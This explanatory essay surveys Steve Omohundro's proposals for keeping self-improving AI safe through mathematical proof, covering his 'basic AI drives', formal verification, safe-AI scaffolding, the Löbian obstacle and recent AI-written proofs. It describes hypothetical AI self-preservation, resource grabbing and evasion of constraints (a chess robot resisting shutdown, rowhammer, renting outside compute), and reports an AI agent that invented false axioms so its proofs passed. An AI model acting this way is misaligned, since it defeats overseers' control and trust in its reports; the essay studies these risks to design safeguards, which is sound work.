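# Steve Omohundro's proposals for keeping self-improving AI safe by mathematical proof

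## What danger do the proposals answer, and what can a proof guarantee?

Steve Omohundro is a computer scientist, with a doctorate in physics, who works on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). In his best-known argument, from 2008, he claims that AI systems will tend to protect themselves, gather resources and improve their own design, almost whatever goals they have. His proposals since then would all let a powerful system run, or act, only where a mathematical proof shows that it will stay within stated limits. According to *Innovative Ideas for a Better World* on his website, he taught computer science at the University of Illinois, worked as a research scientist at Meta, and founded and now heads Beneficial AI Research.

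Omohundro presented a first paper on self-improving AI in San Francisco in 2007. "The Basic AI Drives" followed in early 2008, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. He later proposed a remedy in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), a preprint that a journal published in 2014. Under this Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy, limited, provably safe systems help to build less limited ones. The paper drew wide press coverage, but Omohundro noted in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* (2014) that most articles dwelt on the dangers and only some discussed approaches to safety.

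He returned to the subject in September 2023 with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) trace their approach partly to the 2013 paper and extend it from programs to chips, laboratory machines and contracts. In May 2024 a larger group that included Tegmark, Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a wider family of such approaches. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) then listed projects that might carry the programme forward in *Provably Safe AI*. They hope for a future in which AI still improves itself, but only within proved constraints.

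### The chess robot

The 2013 paper restates the danger in the vocabulary of economics. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers over everything that might follow from the action, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

expected utility of *a* = sum over outcomes *o* of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*)

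A rational agent, in the economists' sense, takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Omohundro expects engineers to build systems of roughly this kind because important tasks call for consistent trade-offs. He gives the example of Israel's Iron Dome missile defence in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* and the other preprint excerpts he posted with it. Each interception uses two $50,000 missiles, while the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and may land in an empty field. To illustrate with invented figures, if a rocket has a one in a thousand chance of doing $10 million of damage, the expected harm is $10,000, and spending $100,000 to stop it is a waste. If the chance is one in ten, the expected harm is $1 million and the system should fire.

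Omohundro (2009) explains a second reason with the example of a traveller in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his 2008 presentation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle and end up no better off. Competitors can make money out of such a person. An AI system that can inspect its own design has an incentive to remove flaws of this sort before anybody exploits them. Omohundro therefore argues that self-improvement pushes systems towards maximising expected utility, even if they did not start that way.

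Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes four kinds of behaviour in a robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games of chess as possible against good players.

The first is self-protection. An unplugged robot wins no games, so plans that prevent unplugging score better than plans that end in it. If the roboticist keeps trying, the best-scoring plan may be to stop the roboticist permanently, because the utility function doesn't penalise murder. Plans that keep copies of the robot in several places also score better, as do plans that guard its utility function. If someone altered the robot to play checkers as well, it would play less chess, which scores worse under its present utility function.

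The goal of playing chess well also leads directly to acquiring resources, because more computing power improves play and money buys chess books and tutors. The utility function does not distinguish between earning that money and robbing a bank for it.

For a chess robot, efficiency means getting more chess from each joule and each unit of memory. Improving the search algorithm takes resources once but benefits the robot for the rest of its life, so the sooner it happens the better. Omohundro adds that the system should shift resources between its subsystems until an extra unit would add the same expected utility in any of them.

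Self-improvement applies the same reasoning to the whole design. To rebuild itself without losing its goal, the robot needs an accurate model of its own workings and an explicit statement of its utility function. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement, because a system that stood to gain from modifying itself would look for a way around a locked operating system. If its designers gave it an aversion to changing its own code, it might build a second program to do the work instead.

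Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning that systems will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. The chess robot is dangerous because its designers specified nothing except chess, and Omohundro concludes that designers must put something in to counter the drives. All this is his premise rather than an established result. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the leading defences of such claims fail to show that a wide range of agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea but doubts how much it predicts.

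Real systems have to approximate the best action because computing it exactly takes too many operations. With S possible sensory inputs, A possible actions and N time steps, the straightforward calculation takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N operations, which is 10^21 when each is ten. Omohundro holds that sufficiently powerful approximations still show all the drives, and that weaker ones may have them without yet being able to act on them. If he is right, good behaviour in a weak system is little evidence of how a stronger successor will behave. That is a reason to want a safeguard that does not depend on the system's capability or goals. Omohundro turns to mathematical proof because, in principle, designers can impose a proved constraint on a system whatever its utility function.

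### What a proof is about

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as a formal model describes it, meets a stated requirement. People who speak loosely of "proved" software confuse four things, which can be illustrated with seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs on a computer may do). Its *specification* is a precise statement of how the kernel must behave, including that no program can change data without permission. Its *implementation* is the thousands of lines of code that make up the kernel. The *formal model* is a mathematical description of what that code does when it runs, such as how each instruction changes the contents of memory. The *physical machine* is the actual chip that runs the code.

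The proof establishes that if the code runs as the model describes, it meets the specification. Checking whether the chip behaves as the model describes takes measurement and testing. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, distinguish a theorem, which follows from axioms by logic, from a claim that a real computer is secure, which rests on observation. Someone who breaks into a verified machine has therefore found a place where the machine differs from the model, and the theorem still holds.

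seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes for granted. The list includes the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on one type of processor and some 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as the model predicts, and that any device able to write to memory without going through the processor behaves properly. seL4's developers regard the list as an advantage, since a reviewer can concentrate on a few specific items instead of the whole program. The public tends to think the proof guarantees more than it does. In February 2018 Murray and van Oorschot counted more than 8,300 pages in Google's results that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free".

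Checking a formal proof is generally much easier than finding one. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step is either an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule, so a program can check it by testing each step against the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the proof language Metamath that has 300 lines of Python code and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. Finding a proof requires a search among possible strings, whose number grows exponentially with length. Even with an alphabet of only two symbols, there are 2^100 strings of length 100, or about 10^30. Good theorem provers do not try them one by one, but no known method avoids an exponential search in every case.

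Proof is attractive for controlling a system more capable than its overseers because they don't have to trust whoever found the proof. If a mistaken or deceitful AI submits an invalid proof, the checker will reject it. Proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof about its own behaviour, is based on this idea. People do have to trust the checker, but at 300 lines it is short enough for a person to read.

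### A computing budget

A small example, invented here for illustration, shows both what such a proof delivers and where it stops. A program needs computing units and must ask a gatekeeper for them. The gatekeeper keeps a running total T, which starts at 0. When the program requests r units, the gatekeeper applies one rule:

- if T + r is at most 100, it grants the request and raises the total to T + r;
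- otherwise it refuses, and the total stays at T.

The proof that T never exceeds 100 uses induction. It shows that the claim holds at the start and that no single request can break it. At the start T is 0, which is below 100. If T is at most 100 after some number of requests and another request arrives, the gatekeeper can only grant or refuse it. If the gatekeeper grants it, the new total is T + r, which the gatekeeper has just checked is at most 100. If the gatekeeper refuses, the total doesn't change, so it is still at most 100. The claim therefore holds after any number of requests.

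Suppose the requests are for 60, 30, 20 and 10 units. The first two bring the total, T, to 60 and then 90. The gatekeeper refuses the third because it would raise T to 110, above the limit of 100, and grants the fourth, which brings T to 100. After that, it refuses every request for more. Specialists call a property like "T is at most 100" an invariant because it stays true for as long as the system runs.

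The proof covers every possible sequence of requests, so it holds whether a random number generator or a superintelligence chooses them. In this sense Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no degree of intelligence lets an AI do what is provably impossible. People can also be sure of the result without understanding the program or knowing its goals.

But the result is about T, in a model where T is an ordinary whole number that only the gatekeeper can change. Suppose a programmer stores the sum in eight bits, which can hold values from 0 to 255 and then wrap round to 0. The total stands at 90 and the program asks for 200. The true sum is 290, but the stored sum is 34, so the gatekeeper hands over 200 units. The implementation doesn't match the model, and verification is good at catching such faults. A proof attempt with an accurate model of eight-bit arithmetic would fail and expose the bug.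 Omohundro cites the Ariane 5 rocket, worth $500 million, which exploded in 1996 after its software tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit one.

A corrupted counter is harder to deal with. In binary, 100 is 1100100. If the first digit flips from 1 to 0, the counter reads 36, and the gatekeeper will grant another 64 units while still following its rule. A cosmic ray could flip the digit by chance. A program could also flip it on purpose, with a technique called rowhammer. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, explains that rapidly changing the memory cells on either side of a protected cell can disturb the one in the middle without anything writing to it. Redundant hardware makes random errors rarer, and Omohundro accepts that for physical systems the best available guarantee is a strict bound on the probability of failure.

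The drives make this worse because a system that would gain from more computing would look for the states in which the model misdescribes the machine, whereas cosmic rays cause such states only by chance. Omohundro writes that "Theorems are only as good as the models they are based on", and how far designers can close the gap between models and physical devices is sharply disputed.

The program might also leave the counter alone and rent time on a second computer. T would stay at 100 and the theorem would remain true, but the program would have as much computing as it could pay for. A drive to acquire resources would lead the program to do this, since the model includes only one of the world's many computers. The designers could add the network connection to the model and then prove that the program cannot open it. That would be a real improvement, but the proof would also depend on assumptions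 about the network hardware.

Finally, the limit may be on the wrong quantity. Suppose the gatekeeper accepts negative requests, which let the program return units, but never checks that the units have come back. The program asks for 100, then minus 50, then 50, and returns nothing. The total never rises above 100, as was proved, but the program has received 150 units. A more serious version of the mistake is to limit computing when the real worry is harm, since 100 units may be enough to break into a bank. The seL4 team warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

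A careful reader will spot a mistake in a two-line rule, but mistakes in a large specification are much harder to find. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. Tegmark and Omohundro put off formalising "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with requirements that are easier to write down, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

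## How would safe-AI scaffolding work?

Omohundro's 2013 strategy begins with requirements that are easy to write down and leaves the hard ones for later systems to help with. He expects people will need powerful autonomous systems to design an infrastructure that can stop dangerous machines and respect human values, but those systems could be dangerous themselves. His solution borrows an idea from the builders of stone arches. A finished arch is stable because its weight presses the stones together, but a half-built one is liable to collapse. Builders therefore laid the stones over a wooden form and removed the form once the arch could stand.

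The scaffolding is a sequence of AI systems, each provably safe and less limited than the one before. The early systems help people model human values and possible forms of government, and they construct proofs that more capable successors are safe. Omohundro hopes to reach powerful technology in this way "without significant risk along the development path". The comparison with building an arch is loose in one respect, because nobody has a test for when an AI system no longer needs its limits, whereas a mason can tell when an arch is complete.

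### The first systems

Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, gives examples of constraints that early systems should provably obey:

- run only on specified hardware;
- use only specified resources;
- shut down reliably under specified conditions;
- limit self-improvement so that these constraints survive it.

Designers would first write formal models of the hardware and programming environment, then prove within those models that the program satisfies the constraints.

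Each constraint blocks a way around another. In the computing-budget example, the program got around its limit of 100 units by renting time on a second computer. A proof that it runs only on specified hardware would prevent that. Neither proof would help much if the program could rewrite the gatekeeper, so the limit on self-improvement has to protect the other limits. As a general fallback, the system should switch itself off if any measurement of its environment leaves a narrow range. *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (Omohundro, 2015) adds a ban on autonomous replication.

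Omohundro intends these constraints to counter the drives. A system may still have a use for more resources, but it has no means of getting them. It also can't order a part or run an experiment, so it is of little use for tasks that involve acting in the world. It can still calculate and provide proofs and models, which is all the scaffold requires.

### Proof and motive together

A system that would gain from breaking a proved constraint has a reason to look for gaps in the formal model, a danger cryptographers know well. Omohundro cites an attack on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical computer. The attack used one virtual machine to extract a secret key from another, supposedly separate one, from traces left in the processor's instruction cache.

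Omohundro wants designers to choose a utility function that makes the system "want" to obey, in addition to proving that it will. The motive would not be enough by itself, because a system that values compliance may still fail to find actions that comply. It also interprets the constraint through its own model of the world, which may differ from the designers' model. For example, a system that values using only its own computers might count any machine it has paid for as its own. It could then rent a data centre and still judge itself fully compliant. An external proof uses the designers' model, in which the list of permitted machines is fixed.

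The proof restrains a system whose goal has come out wrong, and a correct goal removes the system's incentive to search for gaps in the proof's model. Both safeguards can still fail at once. If the designers' model leaves out a network connection and the system counts rented machines as its own, neither safeguard stops it from renting them. The goal is also harder to confirm than the proof. Omohundro wrote in 2015 that an AI taught human morality by reinforcement learning (training by reward) might be safe, but that he could hardly see how people would become convinced enough to deploy it responsibly.

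### Trust at every level

A proof about source code, the text that programmers write, doesn't guarantee what the computer will run, because a compiler first translates the source into machine code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described in his Turing Award lecture how to corrupt that step. His altered compiler added a back door when it compiled Unix, and when it compiled a clean copy of the compiler's own source, it put the same alterations into the new compiler. The attacker could then delete every trace from the source, and later compilers would still carry the attack. Even if someone proved the source of both programs correct, the back door would remain.

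Omohundro concludes that designers need proofs at all levels of a system. He would start with a proof checker, which people can write and inspect directly for whatever machine they use, and build trust upwards. Existing checkers are small enough to make this plausible. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* puts the core of that theorem prover at about 400 lines. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, extends Harrison's work and proves that the prover's rules of inference are sound. It also proves that an implementation of the core in CakeML, a programming language designed for verification, follows those rules.

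All of this still runs on a chip, which designers can constrain only probabilistically, though redundancy helps. The Univac I, an early computer, performed every calculation on two arithmetic units and compared the results. If, hypothetically, each unit independently made one error in a million operations, both would go wrong on the same operation about once in a trillion. But a program that could overheat the machine might make both units fail together. Omohundro has this in mind when he warns that hostile systems will try to push hardware into abnormal physical states where the usual error rates no longer apply.

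Omohundro thought the computers of 2013 were probably reliable enough for systems that only compute. Systems that act in the physical world would be harder to constrain, but he suggested that nanotechnology might eventually make this easier, since a machine whose designers specify the place of every atom would behave more like a program.

### What a limited system must know about its successor

To prove that a successor is safe, an early system needs the successor's design, a formal model of the environment where the successor will act, and a precise definition of safety in that environment. If the successor is a second program confined to the same computer, the model and definition change little. If the successor buys laboratory supplies, the model has to cover suppliers and people who might misuse the goods, and the definition has to specify what counts as misuse. The early system must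 work this out from data its designers supply, because its own constraints prevent it from directly accessing the world it is modelling.

Omohundro expects that defining safety constraints for uncontrolled settings will probably require intelligent systems, and that formalising human strengths and virtues will take much further study. In 2015 he promised to present approaches to these harder specifications later. Ramana Kumar and Benya Fallenstein, who were themselves applying formal methods to AI, called proofs "premature" in their 2017 conference slides, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, because specifications for AI were still unclear.

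The two jobs of the early systems also differ in how well people can check the results. A proof checker will reject a faulty proof, but no checker will detect a faulty model of human values, so the next system may provably satisfy the wrong specification. I expect most of the danger in the scaffold to come from errors in that model.

### The Löbian obstacle

Even with a perfect specification, there is a logical difficulty about trusting a successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff raised it in 2013 in a paper on self-modifying AI. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, restates it with a machine M that may take an action only after verifying some sentence A. M reasons in a formal system S, and builds an assistant that reasons in S too. The assistant reports that it has proved A. M still can't act, because it has learned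 only that S proves A. To get from there to A itself, M needs this principle:

if S proves A, then A is true.

S cannot prove the principle for every sentence. If S could prove "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", then, since S also proves that 0 is not 1, it could deduce that it never proves 0 = 1. This would prove S's consistency within S, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind that includes ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem, from 1955, implies more generally that S can prove the principle for a given sentence only if it can already prove the sentence itself.

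M can ask an assistant for the proof and check it line by line. It can't do this with a successor that will act on its own, because the successor hasn't found its proofs yet. M can't predict them either. Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, argue that a system able to foresee a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor (summarised in MIRI's *New report*, 2015). M has to rely on a general reason to trust the successor, such as that it acts only on valid proofs, but Löb's theorem prevents M from using that reason.

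M could reason in a stronger system than its successor does, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. The stronger system cannot prove itself sound, however, so each generation needs weaker axioms than the last. For a scaffold of 20 stages, the designers could start 20 levels up. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented such a step in a working theorem prover. They had to assume that a "large cardinal" exists, an infinity so large that standard set theory cannot prove there is one. That assumption justifies one step but isn't available again inside it, so to repeat the step they assumed an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that they met engineering difficulties that were not obvious from the earlier theory.

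A fixed outside gatekeeper avoids the obstacle for many of the constraints that Omohundro wants to impose first. The proof about the gatekeeper would still hold if a far more intelligent program replaced the current one, provided that the gatekeeper stayed the same. People relying on the proof would have to believe that the formal system S is sound, but they could believe it on the same grounds as mathematicians, without proving it in S. Weaver similarly proposes letting the second agent prove theorems but never act, or restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. Omohundro's limit on self-improvement can be read as a restriction of that type.

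The obstacle returns if successors may replace the checker, or if safety depends on their own reasoning in situations that no outside mechanism covers. Nada Amin, a computer scientist at Harvard, has built a small system with a replaceable gate, described in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026). A program can modify the interpreter that runs it, but each change must come with a proof that a trusted kernel accepts. One change gives a meaning to the expression (2 3 4), which then evaluates to 24 by multiplication. The kernel accepts this change because existing calculations still give the same answers, but it rejects one that would double every numerical result. Preserving existing answers is much easier to specify than preventing harm to people. The program can also alter the gate's own rules, but only through another gate one level up. Amin lists the proof theory of such repeated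 self-reference among the open questions.

Some researchers doubt that real systems will meet the obstacle in this form. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport follow Stuart Armstrong in noting that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would not prefer to modify itself. One result assumes that the agent's separate choices fit together well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". Using probabilities would also sacrifice the certainty that drew Omohundro to proof. For his early systems, the outside checker looks like the better answer, and specification remains the harder problem.

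### Twenty stages

Omohundro promises "a high confidence of safety at each stage of development". High confidence at each stage can still leave a good deal of risk over the whole sequence. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 stages, that each has a 1% chance of failing, and that the failures are independent. Then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18.

The total failure rate is about 18%. To bring it down to 1%, the designers would need a failure rate of about 0.05% per stage, or one in 2,000.

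Real stages would hardly be independent. If all 20 relied on the same faulty model of a chip, they would tend to fail together. The overall risk might then be closer to 1% than to 18%, but later stages would be unlikely to reveal the fault. Mistakes could also build up, since early systems help write the specifications for later ones.

### Systems outside the scaffold

The strategy does nothing to restrain people who ignore it. Omohundro (2013), in *Some simple systems would be very harmful*, sorts the systems they might build into seven categories, from bad to worse:

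- *Sloppy*: the designers meant it to be safe but made mistakes.
- *Simplistic*: nobody intended harm, but the goal has harmful consequences, as with the chess robot.
- *Greedy*: its utility function rewards control of as much matter and usable energy as possible.
- *Destructive*: it gains utility by using up energy as fast as it can.
- *Murderous*: it gains utility by destroying other systems.
- *Sadistic*: it gains utility by thwarting the goals of others.
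- *Sadoprolific*: it creates as many other systems as possible in order to thwart them.

The last was a late addition, since Omohundro (2012), in *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, had listed six. He worries that these systems differ very little from useful ones. Once designs for powerful autonomous systems are widely available, a simple change to the utility function is enough to turn a useful system into one of these.

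Society can prevent a harmful system from being built, or stop it either early in its deployment or after it has gained significant resources. Omohundro compares the problem to a forest fire, which is fairly easy to put out at the start but can be extremely hard to contain later. Bargaining with the worst kinds of harmful system is difficult because they have no positive goals to bargain over. He reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a destructive system unsure of its survival might accept a merger, in which a new agent would replace both parties and pursue destruction everywhere except in a protected zone. Each side would need strong assurance that the other was not cheating, which Omohundro thinks formal methods could provide.

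If bargaining fails, enforcers have to win by force. Safe systems obey limits that harmful ones ignore, so they need more resources just to match them. If compliance took up half of a safe system's capacity, for example, it would need twice its opponent's resources. Winning would take even more. Omohundro expects an attacker to prevail if its resources are a large enough multiple of the defender's, but nobody knows what that multiple is, and below it the defender may hold out for a long time. Needing such an advantage is a difficulty for a strategy whose first systems are deliberately weak, because someone else may build a strong and harmful system before the scaffold has produced an enforcer.

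Omohundro takes some comfort from the limits on what any system can compute. According to his 2014 Stanford slides, the entire visible universe, used as a quantum computer, could not search 500 bits. The slides put its capacity at 10^122 operations, and 500 bits have about 3 × 10^150 possible values. The claim is right for a search that tries the values one at a time. But Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs only about the square root of that number of steps, roughly 10^75. Cryptography could still withstand such a search if secret keys were longer than about 800 bits.

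Detecting a dangerous system early takes far fewer resources than fighting it, but Omohundro thinks early detection requires pervasive surveillance, which conflicts with freedom. He hopes that intelligent systems could watch for precisely specified classes of dangerous behaviour while provably keeping everything else private. Cryptographers have tools that could help, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything more. These tools would work only as well as the definition of dangerous behaviour, so the enforcers also face the problem of specification.

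### Reception in 2014

The publisher, Taylor & Francis, announced the paper with a press release titled *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*. It opens by warning that a computer beaten at chess could be "a very sore loser", compares the danger to the plot of *The Terminator*, and mentions provably safe systems only at the end. The publisher also made the paper free to read. Omohundro reported in April 2014 that it had become the journal's most downloaded paper ever and linked to 17 articles about it.

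Business Insider, in one of many articles about the danger, illustrated the categories of harmful system with its own examples, including a treadmill that runs too fast and a Monopoly-playing robot that always wins. Some academic readers were also more interested in the danger than in Omohundro's proposed solution. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found his arguments about the drives intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to formalize them mathematically.

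## Can AI write software that is proved safe?

Omohundro's scaffold depends on AI systems that can write proofs about programs. In 2013 people still wrote most such proofs themselves, with some help from software. By 2023, when he and Tegmark wrote *Provably Safe Systems*, machine learning had begun to automate the search for proofs, and they expected it to automate much of the programming too.

Tegmark and Omohundro base their plan for software on proof-carrying code, which they credit to George Necula's 1998 thesis. A supplier sends a program together with a proof. The recipient uses the program and its own specification to work out exactly which statement needs proving, and runs the program only after checking that the proof establishes that statement. The recipient has to derive the statement itself because a dishonest supplier could otherwise attach a valid proof of something easier.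 Early uses covered modest properties such as type safety, which means that a program never treats one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method to requirements such as an AI never escaping or never inventing a bioweapon.

### Four tasks

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the production of such code into four tasks:

- discover the algorithm and the knowledge it needs;
- write the specification;
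- generate code that meets the specification;
- generate a proof that the code meets it.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, includes a task small enough to show the specification, algorithm, code and proof. The program must add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits, lowest digit first, so that 3 is [1, 1] and 4 is [0, 0, 1]. The specification requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s, and its value to equal the sum of the inputs' values. The algorithm could be ordinary addition with a carry. The code implements the algorithm, and the proof shows that the sum is correct for lists of any length.

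Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep control of the specification, with AI helping them notice omissions and doing the rest of the work. In 2023 they thought machine learning was already better than people at discovering algorithms for jobs such as translation, and that writing the code and the proof was the hard part. They recommend producing the two together, because a programmer can often choose a design that makes the proof easier. They also expect AI to break long proofs into pieces, which leaves fewer candidates to search. For example, there are about a million strings of 20 symbols from a two-symbol alphabet, but finding two strings of 10 symbols separately means searching only 2,048 candidates in total.

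The AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker, since a bad checker could accept anything. In practice, people have to protect more than the checker. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, gave an AI agent the cryptographic library curve25519-dalek with the proofs removed, which left 1,178 gaps to fill. The agent reported success on 97.1% of the library's proof obligations. An audit found that 11 of its proofs rested on axioms the agent had invented, and ten of those axioms were false. Under one of them, any string of bytes was the correct compressed form of any point on the curve.

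The verifier had accepted these proofs because it takes axioms as given. The researchers had told the agent in its prompt not to add any, but no program enforced the ban. They automatically enforced only one rule, that the agent must not change the specification, and it held through all 451 rounds of work. They later added automatic checks for new axioms, edits to the verifier's settings and several other tricks. The model was capable of the work, since in a fresh session it proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45.

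### Getting the algorithm out of the network

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, a view they present as controversial. A language model computes its answers with billions of learned numbers, in a way they consider far too messy to verify. They argue that neural networks are especially good for learning because training can adjust each number slightly in whichever direction improves the result. A Python program usually can't be changed slightly, so a search for a good one has to jump between separate possibilities. Once training has found a good algorithm, they think conventional software could run it just as efficiently on the same hardware.

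One way to extract the algorithm is to have the AI write the program itself, much as a physicist who can predict a ball's path can also write down the equation for it. Humans are the only species that does this fairly well, so Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI may need roughly human-level intelligence to do it. Some researchers think that would be too late.

Alternatively, a different AI could inspect the trained network and work out what it computes. This is an ambitious use of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. To measure progress, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest training a network on unsorted lists paired with sorted ones, then giving researchers only the network and having them try to recover the sorting algorithm.

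In 2023 researchers still did most of this work with hand-crafted techniques, and Tegmark and Omohundro wanted AI to automate it. The extraction also has to be exact because a proof requires a program, though a description in words of what a network does may help people monitor it.

In a November 2025 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectured that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can export as code. He pointed out that cats can't code and that people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. If he is right, the most capable systems will be the easiest to replace with software. But he presented no measurements, and the share could grow for a long time without including the abilities people most want.

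### Forecasts and results

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro cited two results on Metamath, whose library then held over 23,000 formal theorems with human-written proofs. OpenAI's GPT-f proved 56.5% of the theorems automatically in 2020, and a system from Meta proved 82.6% in 2022. In 2024 Omohundro and Goldhaber reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD in about two years.

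That forecast has held up well. PutnamBench is a set of formal problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Bursuc and colleagues report that a system called Seed-Prover solved just over half of them in August 2025. Lwin (2026) reports in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* that Claude Opus 5 solved all 672 problems in the version for Lean, a proof language, for an average of $4.72 each.

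AI agents have also completed much longer proofs. Lwin describes one by the model GPT-6 Astra that fills 233 files and about 28,600 lines of Lean. It shows, among other things, that every computation ends in the calculus of constructions, a logical language whose extensions underlie proof assistants such as Lean. A human operator gave the model strategic guidance and dealt with technical failures.

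"Vericoding" is Tegmark's name for having AI generate code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. The vericoding benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, about half of them new, in three languages. A model receives a specification with gaps where the code and proof should go. If its answer fails, it gets the error messages and tries again, up to five times on most tasks. A script rejects answers that use known tricks, such as Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof.

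| Language | Specifications | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 2,334 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The rates in the last column, which Tegmark quotes, are higher than any one model achieved. They exclude specifications that failed quality checks and about 4,000 Lean tasks whose specifications allowed too many trivial solutions. Dafny and Verus both use an automatic solver for much of the logical work, but Verus has to handle the details of real machine arithmetic, including the kind of overflow that would defeat the eight-bit computing budget. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models did worst in Lean because most of their Lean training was on mathematics.

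The paper also reports that the success rate on an easier task, proving code that already exists, rose in just over a year from 68% for a single model to 96% for several models combined. The best single model in 2025 reached 89%. By June 2026, *AxDafny* (2026), a system that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, had reached 92.7% on the same 782 programs.

Lean scores depend heavily on how the model is run. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, an MIT thesis that Tegmark supervised, reran 423 of the Lean tasks. Under roughly the original conditions, with no reasoning before it answered, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, compared with 22.5% for GPT-5 the year before. With reasoning, a memory of its earlier attempts and the ability to search Lean's library, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the tasks within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within 50.

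Most tasks in the benchmark need fewer than 100 lines of code, so they provide little evidence about large systems. Lwin tested the Claude Code and Codex agents on 100 proof tasks from existing verification projects, including compilers and circuit libraries. The agents solved between 93 and 100 of them without his company's framework.

A more hopeful part of the 2024 forecast has not come true. Omohundro and Goldhaber sketched a scenario in which groups would adapt an open model in 2025 to generate verified replacements for existing software, and software vulnerabilities worldwide would rapidly disappear. Yao wrote in his May 2026 thesis that verification was still rare in production software. He also noted that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

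### A verified Signal

Tegmark chose the encrypted messaging app Signal as a demonstration. In his November 2025 talk, he said his group was verifying it and that it would be "the first ever formally verified messaging app". A month earlier, Cryspen, a company that had verified the core of some new Signal code, wrote in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* that verifying the full codebase was "still some distance away".

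The work became a public project, Signal Shot, in April 2026. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, lists its sponsors as Signal, the organisation that develops Lean, and the Beneficial AI Foundation, with which Tegmark works. Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, says the team would prove the abstract protocol secure and individual functions correct, then connect the two sets of proofs, and finally deal with whole sessions and combinations of protocols. Humans write the specifications, AI agents can write the proofs, and Lean checks them.

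AI has already made some of this work cheap. Three people had earlier spent five months verifying the library that Sun and colleagues tested, which is part of Signal. With its automatic checks in place, Sun and colleagues' system wrote a new proof in 11.4 hours for $467. They warn against comparing the two efforts directly, because people had already given the system the top-level specifications, a library of trusted facts and the order in which to prove things.

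In November 2026 Google DeepMind proved several security properties of Signal's reference implementation (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. The paper describes these as the first proofs to link such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol. The proofs are about machine code, so within the part they cover, a compiler corrupted in Thompson's way could not add a back door that broke the proved properties.

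The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody needs to read. But people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor's instructions. That is a lot to get right, given that an expert needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem. An AI agent wrote the specifications too, under human guidance, so people were partly reviewing work that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted humans to do.

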